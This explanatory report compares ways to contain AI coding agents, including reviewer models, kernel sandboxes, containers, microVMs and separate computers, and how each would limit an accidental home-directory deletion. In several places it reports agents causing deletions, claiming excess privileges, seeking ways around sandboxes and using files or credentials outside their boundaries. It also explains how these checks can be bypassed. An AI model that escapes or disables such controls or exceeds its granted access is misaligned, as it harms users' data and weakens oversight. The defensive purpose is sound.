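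The yearly risk depends heavily on the reviewer's miss rate. With the earlier illustrative figures of 125,000 actions and a 1 in 100,000 chance that each causes an irreversible disaster, the yearly risk was 71%. If every disastrous action went to a reviewer that missed 97 per 1,000, the risk would fall to about 11%. If the reviewer missed 929 per 1,000, it would still be 69%. Both miss rates come from tests of Auto-review, and a user can't easily know which test their requests resemble.

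### What a reviewing model adds, and what it can't promise

A reviewing model can take the user's intention into account, which a sandbox can't. It can allow `rm -rf build` if the user asked to delete the build folder and refuse it if the user asked to look through the folder. Auto mode can review shell commands inside the workspace this way, while the Codex sandbox lets them run unreviewed there. Anthropic's current rules also address some of the mistakes with shell variables that caused earlier deletions. By default, the classifier blocks `rm -rf "$VAR"` if it can't find what `$VAR` was set to, until Claude writes out the full path or the user names it.

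Review can also work where no hard boundary exists. If an agent needs access to a cloud account, a sandbox that allows the connection lets bad requests to that account through along with good ones. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the assignment because the role didn't match the request.

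But the reviewer can lose a limit that the user states only in conversation, just as the agent can. Anthropic warns that the classifier rereads such limits from the transcript, so compaction can remove them, as probably happened with Summer Yue's email. It recommends a deny rule when the user needs a firm guarantee. A rule against `rm` still leaves a gap because it matches the text of a command, and Zhong and colleagues point out that `unlink`, `find -delete` and Python's `os.remove` also delete files.

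Both companies say that review lowers the risk but doesn't guarantee safety. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He would rather find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

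## Sandboxes and containers that share the computer's kernel

Unlike a reviewing model, a process sandbox can block a dangerous command without recognising it as dangerous, because the kernel checks only which file or network address a program is trying to use.

### How a sandbox stops the deletion of a home directory

Suppose Codex is working in `~/projects/report` on Ana's Mac and repeats July's mistake by running `rm -rf "$HOME"`. With the default sandbox, this happens:

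1. Codex starts a shell with a sandbox policy attached, and every program that the shell starts inherits the policy.
2. The shell expands `$HOME` to `/Users/ana` and starts `rm`.
3. `rm` can't change the disk itself. To delete `/Users/ana/Documents/tax.pdf`, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel.
4. The kernel checks whether Ana's account may delete the file. It may, and without a sandbox the file would now be gone.
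5. The kernel also checks the policy, which allows changes only in the workspace. The file is outside the workspace, so the kernel leaves it in place and returns an error.
6. `rm` prints "Operation not permitted" and tries the next file.

`rm` works through the whole home directory in this way, and almost everything survives. The exception is `~/projects/report`, which is the workspace, so the kernel allows `rm` to delete files there. The project's git history would survive because Codex makes it read-only, but Ana would lose any edits she had not saved in git.

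The sandbox also stops `find -delete` and Python's `os.remove`, which a rule against `rm` would miss, because they need the same kind of system call as `rm`. A blocked deletion produces an error message that alerts the agent to its mistake. The agent may then look for a way around the barrier, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in OpenAI's tests, but every further attempt inside the sandbox goes through the same check.

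Codex includes a command that runs any other command in its sandbox, according to OpenAI. Ana can use it to try to create an empty file on her desktop. If the file appears, the sandbox isn't protecting that folder.

### Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp

Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS. Codex starts each command through the Mac program `sandbox-exec`, with a profile that lists what the command may do. Codex writes these profiles itself, so it can change the limits when the user changes the settings.

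On Linux, agent programs combine several tools, including Bubblewrap, which starts a program with its own view of the file system. In that view, most of the disk can be read-only and some folders can be missing. If Ana used Linux, `rm` would fail with a "Read-only file system" error when it reached her tax file.

Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, also restricts access to files, but without building a new view of the file system. A program gives the kernel a list of the folders it will use and what it will do there. Neither that program nor any program it starts can extend the list later.

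Seccomp filters system calls by type. It can stop a program from opening network connections, but it can't block access to one file while allowing access to another, because it has no access to file names. So it works best alongside a tool that can. In November 2025 Codex paired seccomp with Landlock, according to OpenAI, and by May 2026 it paired it with bubblewrap by default. Claude Code also uses bubblewrap on Linux.

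### What Windows offers

Windows had no ready-made equivalent when Wiesen began work on Codex's sandbox in September 2025. AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, suits apps whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may start almost any program. Wiesen also considered integrity levels, which prevent less trusted programs from changing more trusted files, but he would have had to mark the user's project as less trusted, which would have let every other low-trust program on the computer change it too.

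His first prototype limited writing well but not network access. It set variables that directed network traffic to a dead address, but this blocked traffic only from programs that consulted those variables. A program could ignore them and open its own connection.

The current version creates two extra Windows accounts, one with network access and one without, and runs the agent's commands under one of them. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from the offline account. Windows lets a command change a file only if both the account and a special sandbox identity have permission. Codex gives that identity permission to change files in the workspace but not the rest of the user's files. The setup needs an administrator's approval because ordinary users can't add firewall rules.

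Claude Code's sandbox still doesn't run directly on Windows. According to Anthropic, Windows users can run it in WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows, or put the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.

Microsoft is now building a shared system so that each developer doesn't have to repeat Wiesen's work. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), published in June, announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC. A developer lists the files and network addresses that an agent needs, and Windows enforces the list. The announcement describes two forms of isolation:

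- Process isolation limits a program's access to files and the network while it runs in the user's own environment. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, has adopted it.
- Session isolation runs the agent under a separate account and keeps it away from the user's desktop, clipboard and keyboard input. The first release supports only agents that don't need a desktop of their own.

Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that MXC became generally available in October. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a Windows blog post from the same week, gives the example of an agent updating a website. The agent may read the live server's settings to see how the site runs, but if it tries to change them because that seems the quickest fix, Windows blocks the change.

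An agent on Windows gets this protection only if its developer uses MXC and writes a narrow enough policy. Microsoft says OpenClaw can run its Gateway with MXC, which would restrict a part of OpenClaw that its own sandbox doesn't cover.

### The defaults, and 84% fewer prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI documented these sandbox defaults in May 2026:

| | Claude Code's sandbox | Codex's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
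| On by default | No, the user types `/sandbox` | Yes |
| Applies to | Shell commands | Shell commands and built-in file edits |
| Reading | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer |
| Writing | The working folder | The workspace, except git data and Codex's own settings |
| Network | Approved sites, with a prompt for each new one | Off |

In a folder without version control, where a bad edit is harder to undo, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode.

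The sandbox has mattered more in Codex since August 2026. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that on 20 August OpenAI retired an optional policy under which Codex asked the user before running any command that changed something, even one the sandbox already confined.

Sandboxes also reduce interruptions, because when the kernel limits the damage a command can do, a program can run it without asking the user. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. With that reduction, someone who spends ten seconds on each of 500 prompts a day would spend about 13 minutes on them instead of 83.

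The figure is a count of prompts, not accidents, so it doesn't show how much damage the sandbox prevented. Fewer prompts may still improve safety indirectly, because users may read each one more carefully.

### A separate user account

Operating systems already protect users from each other, so Ana could create a second account called `agent` and run the agent under it. Her files belong to her account, so the kernel's ordinary permission check would block the deletion. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) compares ways to isolate agents on Linux and lists minimal setup as an advantage of using a separate account.

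The agent can still read any file that Ana's settings leave open to other accounts. Windows normally keeps each user's profile folder private. Ubuntu Linux made new home directories readable by other accounts until 2021, and directories created before then may still be readable.

To work on Ana's project, the agent needs either a copy of it or permission to change the original, and it can destroy whichever it gets. It also can't install system-wide software without help. Ana could let it use `sudo`, which runs a command as the administrator, but Nagashima points out that unrestricted `sudo` defeats the separation, because an administrator can open and delete her files.

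### Docker and Podman containers

A container's file system starts from a prepared image, which might contain a small Linux system and some programming tools. Docker and Podman are programs that create containers. A container can't see the user's files unless the user mounts a folder into it, as in this Docker command:

`docker run -it -v ~/projects/report:/work ubuntu`

The part after `-v` makes Ana's project available inside the container as `/work`. If an agent in the container runs `rm -rf ~`, it deletes the container's home directory, which Ana can replace by starting a new container. But if it runs `rm -rf /work`, it deletes the contents of the real project. Adding `:ro` after `/work` makes the mount read-only, but then the agent has to save its results somewhere else.

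A container limits what the agent can read much better than the default sandboxes do. The agent can read the image, the project and any keys that Ana passes in, but not the rest of her home directory. But the container usually has full network access unless the user restricts it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish example developer set-ups that add a firewall.

Docker normally has a background service that runs as the administrator and accepts requests through a special file, the Docker socket. If Ana mounts that socket in the agent's container so that the agent can manage containers, the agent can get around its own container's limits by requesting a new one with her whole disk mounted in it. Podman doesn't need such a service, and both Podman and Docker can run under an ordinary account. This helps protect the operating system, but a program that escaped from such a container could still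 delete Ana's photographs, because they belong to her ordinary account.

### Stanford's jai

Stanford's *jai* is a free Linux sandbox for people who find containers too much trouble for a quick job. The user types `jai` before the usual command, as in `jai codex`. In its casual mode, the working folder stays writable, the home directory becomes copy-on-write, temporary folders are private, and the rest of the computer is read-only.

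With copy-on-write, the agent sees the real files, but its changes go into a separate layer. If it edits a settings file, the layer stores the edited copy and the original stays the same. If it deletes the home directory, the layer records the deletion, so the files disappear from the agent's view but not from Ana's. The working folder has no such layer, so deleting files there deletes the originals. Any changes Ana wants elsewhere in her home directory stay in the layer until she copies them out.

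Casual mode protects files from damage, but the agent can still read them. Strict mode offers more privacy by giving the agent an empty home directory and a separate account. Stanford warns that even strict mode isn't equivalent to a virtual machine.

| Set-up | What the agent can read | Which of Ana's files it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's or Claude Code's sandbox | Nearly everything | The workspace |
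| Separate account | Its own files and whatever Ana's account leaves open | Anything she lets that account change |
| Container with one folder mounted | The container and that folder | The mounted folder |
| jai in casual mode | Nearly everything in her account | The working folder |

### Secrets that the agent can read

Coding agents can read much of the disk because compilers and other tools load their settings and libraries from all over it, and a strict limit on reading would break many of these tools. This access also covers SSH keys and private letters, and blocking writes does not keep them secret.

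An agent can expose a password by mistake. If it can't log in to a database, it might print the settings file, including the password, to find out why, and then save the output in a log inside the project. If Ana later publishes the project, she publishes the password too. Turning off the network for shell commands doesn't stop the agent program from sending what it reads to the company that runs the model. Anthropic notes that this happens with or without a sandbox.

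Users can make private files unreadable. Codex can block chosen files, and OpenAI's *Permissions* shows a profile that blocks every file ending in `.env`, where developers often keep keys, even inside the workspace. In Claude Code, these project settings block shell commands from reading the home directory but make an exception for the project:

`"denyRead": ["~/"], "allowRead": ["."]`

Here `.` means the project folder. In the user's personal settings, it means `~/.claude`, according to Anthropic, so putting it there would leave the project folder blocked. That mistake is at least safe, because Claude's commands would fail and Ana would notice.

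### Boundaries drawn too wide

A sandbox protects only what is outside it. If Ana starts Codex in her home directory, the home directory becomes the workspace, and the kernel lets Codex delete files there. Mounting the whole home directory in a container has the same effect.

Less extreme versions are common because they save time. In the configuration OpenAI describes for its own staff, Codex can automatically write anywhere in `~/development`. An employee who keeps twenty projects there doesn't have to approve access to each one, but a single wrong command could delete all twenty.

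Some files are risky to leave writable even though they hold no valuable data. A shell runs the commands in `~/.bashrc` whenever it starts, so if the agent adds a faulty line to that file, the line runs with all of Ana's permissions the next time she opens a terminal. Git can also run scripts from a project's `.git/hooks` folder, which is one reason to make git data read-only.

The same delay can occur with ordinary project files. For example, the agent might write a clean-up script that deletes the wrong folder. The script fails in the sandbox, but it would delete the folder if Ana later ran it in her own terminal.

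### Links and the order of checks

Suppose `~/projects/report/pictures` is a link to `~/Pictures`, which is outside the workspace. An agent program that checks only the text of the path allows a deletion there because the path begins with the name of the workspace. The operating system then follows the link and deletes the photographs in `~/Pictures`.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it built Claude Cowork, and concluded that a program has to resolve links before it checks a path. Seatbelt does this, and on a Mac `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`. A user who wants to allow writing there therefore has to enter `/private/tmp` in the settings of Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a tool that runs a whole program in a sandbox.

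A sandbox that checks a path's real target could also have stopped September's deletion through Windows junctions, if the live files were outside the workspace. But the agent was Claude Code, which has no built-in sandbox for programs that run directly on Windows.

### Tools that run outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules inside the agent program instead. MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, run on the computer without the sandbox's limits. An MCP server that manages files could therefore delete Ana's photographs even if the sandbox works as designed.

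Some commands, including Docker, don't work in the sandbox, so Anthropic suggests adding Docker to a list of commands that run outside it. An agent with unrestricted use of Docker could then mount the home directory in a new container and delete the directory's contents.

The sandbox runtime closes most of these gaps by running all of Claude Code, including its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers, inside Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Anthropic still describes the runtime as a beta. On Linux, it identifies the sensitive files to protect only at startup, so it can miss the git hooks of a project that the agent downloads later.

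OpenClaw and similar agents have a related weakness. Pirch and colleagues examined four of them and found that each checked file access at the same privilege level as it processed incoming text. A fault in the part that reads messages can therefore also disable the check. If the kernel makes the check instead, a fault in the agent program doesn't disable it.

### Ways to switch it off

When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may retry it with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` setting. The request goes through the normal permission process, so a tired user can approve it. Codex can also ask to leave its sandbox, and Auto-review may decide whether to allow it. Protection against commands approved this way depends on the quality of the review.

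Claude Code users can turn off the retry option by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes it stop instead.

Codex users can also switch to full-access mode. OpenAI prevents its own staff from doing this by allowing them only the read-only and workspace modes. Home users can usually undo such a restriction because they administer their own computers.

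### What sharing a kernel means

Every program in a process sandbox or container sends its system calls to a kernel that also serves programs outside it. On Linux, this is normally the kernel of the user's computer. On Macs and Windows computers, Docker Desktop runs Linux containers in a virtual machine, so they share the virtual machine's kernel. A folder mounted from the user's computer is still the real folder, not a copy.

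The kernel can read and change everything on the computer, so a program can ignore the sandbox policy if a kernel bug lets it run its own instructions with the kernel's powers. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and the code behind any of them could contain such a bug. Seccomp reduces the number of calls a program can use. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes control of that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that keeps the virtual machine apart from the real computer.

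A process sandbox can be strong enough to contain honest mistakes even if a skilled attacker could break it, provided that its policy is narrow and actually switched on. Exploiting a kernel bug takes a precise sequence of unusual requests, whereas a mistaken `rm -rf "$HOME"` makes ordinary ones, which the kernel correctly refuses. The same is true of commands that go wrong because of a lost variable or a misread Windows path.

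More capable agents make that distinction less clear, because an agent may escape a sandbox just to finish its task, as Claude models have done. Microsoft cites models' growing ability to escape as a reason to add small virtual machines to MXC. For now, an agent on a home computer has much easier ways out than a kernel bug, such as asking to run without the sandbox or using a tool that was never inside it.

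How much a sandbox lowers the risk depends on where the accidents would happen. The earlier illustrative rate of one irreversible disaster per 100,000 actions gave a yearly risk of 71%. If nine in ten of those disasters would have destroyed files outside the workspace, a sandbox that blocked them all would lower the risk to 12%. If only half would have done so, the risk would still be 46%. Ana can lower her risk by starting the agent in the one project it needs and keeping the only copies of her files somewhere else.

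## Virtual machines and separate computers

A virtual machine protects Ana's files by running the agent on a simulated computer whose disk doesn't contain them, whereas a process sandbox relies on her own kernel to block the agent's requests for them. The real computer and its operating system are called the host, and the system inside the virtual machine is called the guest.

### How a hypervisor separates guest and host

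macOS, Windows and Linux all come with the core of a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. It provides the guest with the parts of a computer:

- Processor. The guest's instructions run directly on the real processor, but in a restricted mode. If the guest tries to do something that would affect the whole machine, the processor stops it and hands control to the hypervisor, which simulates the effect for the guest alone.
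- Memory. The guest gets a share of the real memory, say 4 GB. Its kernel numbers that share from zero, as if it were all the memory in the computer, and the processor translates each number into a real location. No number the guest can use leads to memory outside its share.
- Disk. The guest's disk is usually one large file on the host. The guest's kernel treats it as an ordinary drive and keeps its own folders there.
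- Devices. The hypervisor simulates a network card and, if the guest has a desktop, a screen and keyboard.

The guest's kernel, not Ana's own, answers the system calls that programs in the guest make.

### The same deletion inside a guest

Suppose Ana runs Codex in a Linux guest on her Mac, with full access inside the guest, and it repeats July's mistake by running `rm -rf "$HOME"`:

1. The guest's shell expands `$HOME` to `/home/agent`, the agent's home directory in the guest.
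2. `rm` asks the guest's kernel to delete the files there. They belong to the agent's account, so the kernel agrees.
3. The guest's kernel updates its list of files and writes the changes to its disk.
4. The hypervisor writes those changes into the large file on the Mac that serves as the guest's disk.
5. macOS sees one program changing one file, which it has permission to do. Nothing in `/Users/ana` changes.

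The command succeeds, and the agent loses its own home directory, including any work that Ana hadn't yet copied out. She can replace the rest by creating a new guest. Even `rm -rf /*`, run as the guest's administrator, would ruin only the guest.

Unlike a process sandbox, the guest gives no error message, so the agent may not notice its mistake until a later step fails.

Deleting a file in a mounted folder, however, deletes the original. If Ana mounts `~/projects/report` in the guest, the guest's kernel passes requests about that folder to a program on the Mac, which carries them out on the real files. The Mythic Society lost its records this way. The hypervisor didn't fail in that case, because the guest had permission to change the Windows computer's drives.

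Ana can avoid mounting anything by copying the project into the guest and copying the results back. A mistake can then destroy at most the work done since the last copy. She has to remember to make the copies and keep track of which version is newer.

### Full virtual machines, microVMs and spare computers

A full virtual machine simulates a complete computer and can run an ordinary operating system with a desktop, so it suits agents that use graphical programs. A microVM has a minimal kernel and only a few simulated devices. It starts much faster and gives an attacker less code to search for bugs. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports that Amazon runs its customers' code in microVMs made by a program called Firecracker.

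Prasakis, a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built SideKernel to make microVMs convenient for people who use Claude Code on a Mac. Ana would type `sidekernel` in her project folder to start a new microVM with that folder mounted in it. If the agent needs a file from outside that folder, it runs `sk-drop`, and Ana approves the transfer in a window on her Mac. SideKernel discards the microVM afterwards, but a `save` command keeps any programs the agent installed.

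The mounted folder is writable, so the agent can destroy anything in it. Prasakis accepts that risk because people expect a coding agent to work on the current folder. SideKernel protects Ana from deletions about as well as Codex's default sandbox does. Its main advantage is privacy, since the agent can't read the letters or SSH keys elsewhere in her home directory. If she starts SideKernel in her home directory, she loses both protections.

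A spare computer needs no hypervisor, so it has no hypervisor bugs for an agent to exploit. It also runs programs at full speed, and Nagashima considers it a credible choice for people who already own one. But if the agent wrecks the operating system, Ana has to repair it from outside, for instance with an installation disk. She also has to avoid linking it to her main computer. For example, if she signs in to the same iCloud account on both Macs, a deletion in a synced folder on the spare one will spread to her main one.

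| | Full virtual machine | MicroVM | Spare computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one bad command can destroy | The guest and any writable mounted folders | The guest and any writable mounted folders | That computer and any drives or synced folders connected to it |
| What an agent would need to break out | A bug in the hypervisor or its simulated devices | The same, but with less code to attack | A way into the main computer over the network |
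| Main costs | Memory, disk space and a second system to maintain | Less memory, but usually no desktop | The hardware and a second system to maintain |

### Claude Cowork's chosen folders

Anthropic wanted Claude Cowork's office users to have a boundary that was always on and that they didn't have to understand. The first version ran the whole agent in a Linux virtual machine, using the hypervisors that Apple and Microsoft supply with their operating systems.

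The guest could see only two things on the host, which were the folder that the user had chosen and a folder called `.claude`. Anthropic offers three ways to mount a folder:

- Read-only lets Claude open files but not change them.
- Read-write lets Claude change and delete them.
- Read-write-no-delete lets Claude change files but not delete them.

The third mode would stop `rm -rf` from emptying a folder of photographs. It protects less well against bad edits, because an agent can erase a finished thesis without deleting any file, by saving an empty document over it.

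The user's passwords and keys stay in the host's keychain. The virtual machine receives a temporary token with narrower permissions, and Anthropic can revoke that token without logging the user out elsewhere. An agent in the virtual machine that printed every secret it could find would therefore expose much less of value than one running directly on the laptop.

Claude originally worked as an ordinary Linux user and, by Anthropic's account, was unaware that it was in a virtual machine. No program outside the virtual machine was authorized to make exceptions, so no approval could let a command run outside it. In Claude Code, by contrast, the user can approve a request to skip the sandbox.

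Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms for the virtual machine. Two operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work if Claude gained administrator rights inside it. The other four depend on the virtual machine and could fail if it were compromised. Anthropic kept these four simple because it relies on the first two.

### Why Anthropic moved the agent loop

Cowork at first ran everything in the guest. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent didn't start either, so Claude couldn't explain the problem or help fix it. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop to the host but kept running shell commands and code in the guest.

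Anthropic says this had minimal impact on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network addresses that Claude's code can reach. That is true for the July mistake, since an `rm -rf "$HOME"` would still run in the guest and delete the guest's home directory.

The change matters more for Claude's file tools. Once the loop ran on the host, a check in Anthropic's program limited which files those tools could reach. If the program checks a path incorrectly, for example by following a link too late, the tools could change files outside the connected folders. In the first design, the same mistake would have affected only the guest and whatever the user had mounted, because the user's other files weren't on the guest's disk.

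Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the guest. They were harder to inspect there and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated. Some had to use a database or another program on the host, which they couldn't do from inside the guest. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user chooses to install, so the virtual machine doesn't limit what they do.

### KVM-Agent's replaceable guest

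KVM-Agent, which Nagashima of the Czech Academy of Sciences released in November 2026, gives the agent more power inside the guest and less access to the host. Nagashima designed it for small research groups that can't afford a security team. It runs on Ubuntu Linux and is named after KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that lets Linux run virtual machines.

The set-up program downloads Ubuntu, checks that the copy is genuine, and creates a guest with a desktop. It then installs several agents, including Codex and Claude Code. The agents can use `sudo` without a password, but only in the guest. This access lets them install a compiler or repair a broken package without waiting for the user.

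KVM-Agent doesn't mount host folders, so the user copies the project into the guest, reviews the results and copies them out. Nagashima intends each guest to hold one project, so that a mistake in one project can't reach the others, but the software doesn't enforce this. If something goes wrong, the user saves any useful results, deletes the guest and creates another.

Nagashima assumes that an agent may take complete control of the guest, and lists what would still be at risk:

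| What could go wrong | What limits it | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent destroys important data | No host folders in the guest, and normally one project per guest | Everything in that guest, unless a backup exists |
| Data or credentials leak | Main passwords stay on the host | Tokens in the guest and text on the shared clipboard |
| The agent attacks other machines | Firewall rules and optional network limits | The internet and any machines the user allows |
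| The agent takes control of the host | The hypervisor, with no shared devices | Bugs in the hypervisor, or a host that is already compromised |
| The agent uses up resources or money | Caps on memory, processors and disk, and some providers' spending limits | The host's disk can still fill up, and budget alerts don't stop spending |
| A false machine poses as the guest, or harmful files come out of it | Identity checks and a quarantine for retrieved files | Exported code, clipboard text and the first connection during recovery |
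| The agent erases or falsifies its records | Logs that help to diagnose faults | Any log that the guest's administrator can edit |

An ordinary mistake by an agent can affect the host without an escape from the virtual machine, for example by filling the host's disk. Virtual disks often start small and grow as the guest fills them. Suppose Ana has 150 GB free and creates three guests, each with a limit of 100 GB. Two are already half full when an agent in the third leaves a program writing to a log all night. The host can then run out of space before any guest reaches its limit, and programs on the host may fail to save Ana's own work.

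Nagashima shares the clipboard between guest and host because users often need to copy a login address from the guest into their normal browser. The tradeoff is that the guest can also read whatever Ana copies on the host, such as a password.

KVM-Agent can also hand long jobs to guests on other computers. The main guest becomes a manager with administrator rights in these worker guests. This speeds up building and testing software, but errors can spread further, since a bad clean-up command on the manager could also run on all the workers. Nagashima advises keeping the manager and its workers on the same project.

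His group has used KVM-Agent in four projects and found the upkeep manageable. He hasn't yet measured how long set-up and recovery take or tested the controls against a fully compromised guest, so the evidence for the design is mainly the track record of virtual machines in general.

### Microsoft's advice on OpenClaw

Microsoft advised on 19 February 2026 that OpenClaw is "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation." It recommends that organisations wanting to try the agent use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer that nobody uses for daily work. It also recommends giving the agent its own accounts with limited permissions and access only to data that isn't sensitive. Users are told to treat the whole environment as disposable and have a plan for rebuilding it.

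The advice is aimed mainly at attacks. OpenClaw can install skills, which are add-ons that may contain code, from a public collection where people have published malware. It also reads messages that may contain hidden instructions, which it can save in its memory and follow later. Isolation also limits the damage from mistakes.

Microsoft's conditions have to be met together. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent ran on a separate Mac mini, so it couldn't reach her other computer, but it had access to her real email account and deleted messages from it. An agent with an empty account of its own couldn't have deleted her messages, but it also couldn't have sorted her inbox, which was why she was using OpenClaw.

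Microsoft accepts this consequence and says that for most environments the right decision may be not to use OpenClaw at all. A company can follow that advice more easily than someone who has already decided they want an assistant. The advice predates MXC, Microsoft's own isolation system for Windows agents.

### What a virtual machine costs to use

A virtual machine is usually only slightly slower than the computer it runs on. Nagashima cites a study in which KVM ran at 95.9% of the real computer's speed when building the Linux kernel. At that speed, a build that takes an hour directly on the computer would take about 63 minutes in the guest. Memory is a bigger problem on a laptop. If Ana has 16 GB and lets a guest use 8 GB, her browser and other programs may have to share the other 8 GB.

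Sharing files can be awkward even when the folder is mounted. Prasakis tested five microVM products for the Mac, including his own, and none of them notified the guest when a file changed on the host. Many developers keep a program running that rebuilds a website whenever they save a file. If Ana edits the file on her Mac and that program runs in the guest, it may not rebuild the site.

Networking causes similar trouble. If the agent starts a test website in the guest and tells Ana to open `localhost:5000`, her browser looks for it on the Mac, because `localhost` means "this computer". The host has to forward port 5000 to the guest. SideKernel does so automatically, and Docker Sandboxes, a free product from Docker, needs one command. With the other three products, Ana would have to choose the port before starting the guest, when she may not know which one the agent will need.

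A virtual machine on a Mac usually runs Linux, and an agent in a Linux virtual machine can't test a Mac app. For some developers, this rules out Linux virtual machines.

Isolating Claude from the host also makes it harder for companies to monitor what Claude does. Many companies run security software that watches each computer for suspicious programs, but Anthropic found that this software detects Claude Cowork only as a single hypervisor process and can't inspect activity inside the guest. Administrators can retrieve a record of events afterwards, though Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

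### How many people isolate their agents

Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. He asked about any kind of isolation, including virtual machines, separate computers and tools that share the host's kernel:

| Use of an isolated environment | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use one now | 26 | 38.2% |
| Used one but stopped | 7 | 10.3% |
| Never used one | 35 | 51.5% |

The survey was informal, and its sample was far from typical. Prasakis recruited people through his professional contacts, a Zurich start-up community and Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. He thinks actual use is probably well below 38%.

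Fewer still used a virtual machine. Twelve of the 26 current users named Docker Sandboxes and nine named a full virtual machine. People could give more than one answer, so between 12 and 21 used at least one of these, or 18% to 31% of the 68. Two used a separate computer.

On the other hand, some of the 35 who had "never" used isolation may have been partly protected. Seven said the sandbox built into their agent was enough. People who keep Codex's default settings have a process sandbox without setting anything up, and could have answered the question either way.

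Among the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble with networking, eight had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, and seven found file sharing hard or slow. Only four complained about speed. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Of the seven who had stopped, six said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

Prasakis concludes that better usability would help more people adopt isolation, and he designed SideKernel around these complaints. But of the 35 people who had never tried isolation, 21 had never considered it and 11 didn't know of a good option, while only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. For people who have never considered isolation, a default setting would probably make more difference than an easier product.

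Prasakis then compared the five products on 23 features related to the complaints. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12. These scores favour SideKernel somewhat, because he chose the features, built one of the products and did the testing. He left out a sixth product, VibeBox, because he couldn't get it to work on either of two Macs. SideKernel has not had a formal security review.

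### The dispute after the July deletions

When Codex deleted users' home directories in July 2026, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy called running agents without virtualization "insane". Others replied that backups and simpler safeguards were enough.

Virtualization is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the mistake. A virtual machine that shared no folders with the host would have protected the user's files from July's `$HOME` mistake, December's stray `~/` and September's deletion through junctions. It would also have kept the agent from reading those files, which a backup can't do.

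His critics could point out that, by OpenAI's account, Codex's sandbox was usually off in the July cases, and leaving it on would probably have prevented most of the damage without extra memory or set-up. They could also point out that Joey Kudish recovered from his loss with backups, as eWeek reported.

Much of the disagreement is about how much trouble a virtual machine is and what the user would lose without one. Suppose a virtual machine takes Ana four hours to set up and another five minutes on each of 250 working days, or about 25 hours in the first year. Suppose also that if her home directory were destroyed, she would lose 200 hours of work without a backup, but only five with one. Without a backup, the virtual machine saves her time on average if the yearly chance of such a loss is above 12.5% (25/200). With a backup, it can't save her time even if the loss is certain, because she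 would spend 25 hours to avoid losing five.

A more convenient microVM that costs her only one hour a year changes the result:

| | Yearly risk at which it pays, without a backup | With a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Guest that costs 25 hours a year | 12.5% | Never |
| MicroVM that costs 1 hour a year | 0.5% | 20% |

These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real risk, but they show why sensible people can disagree. Szegedy's position is strongest for someone who has no backup and can set up a virtual machine in an hour. His critics have the better argument for someone who has a good backup and only wants to avoid losing files.

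The calculation leaves out losses that can't be measured in hours. If an agent deletes the only photograph of a temple inscription, no amount of work will bring it back, and a backup doesn't help once an agent has sent a private letter to the wrong person. Ana's backup disk may also be plugged into the computer when the agent makes its mistake, and the agent could erase it too unless it is running in a guest that has no access to the disk.

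### When the boundary itself fails

Virtual machines can have bugs too, and capable agents have become better at finding them. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment meant to keep them off the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine isn't enough to contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills.

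These tests measured hacking ability, so the models were deliberately trying to break into systems, whereas an agent that deletes the wrong folder does so by mistake. In Anthropic's own products, the hypervisor has been dependable, but a network filter that the company wrote itself failed. The more relevant danger for Ana is that an agent trying hard to finish its task will use an opening that somebody left in the boundary.

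Anthropic tests whether a model will reach outside its sandbox by weakening the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

The 3.1% is closer to the chance that the model uses an opening it comes across than to the chance that it escapes from a sound virtual machine, because the openings in the test were put there on purpose. If Ana's set-up gave the agent 20 separate chances like those in the test, each with a 3.1% risk, the chance that it would use at least one would be about 47%. Mythos 5 would almost certainly have used at least one.

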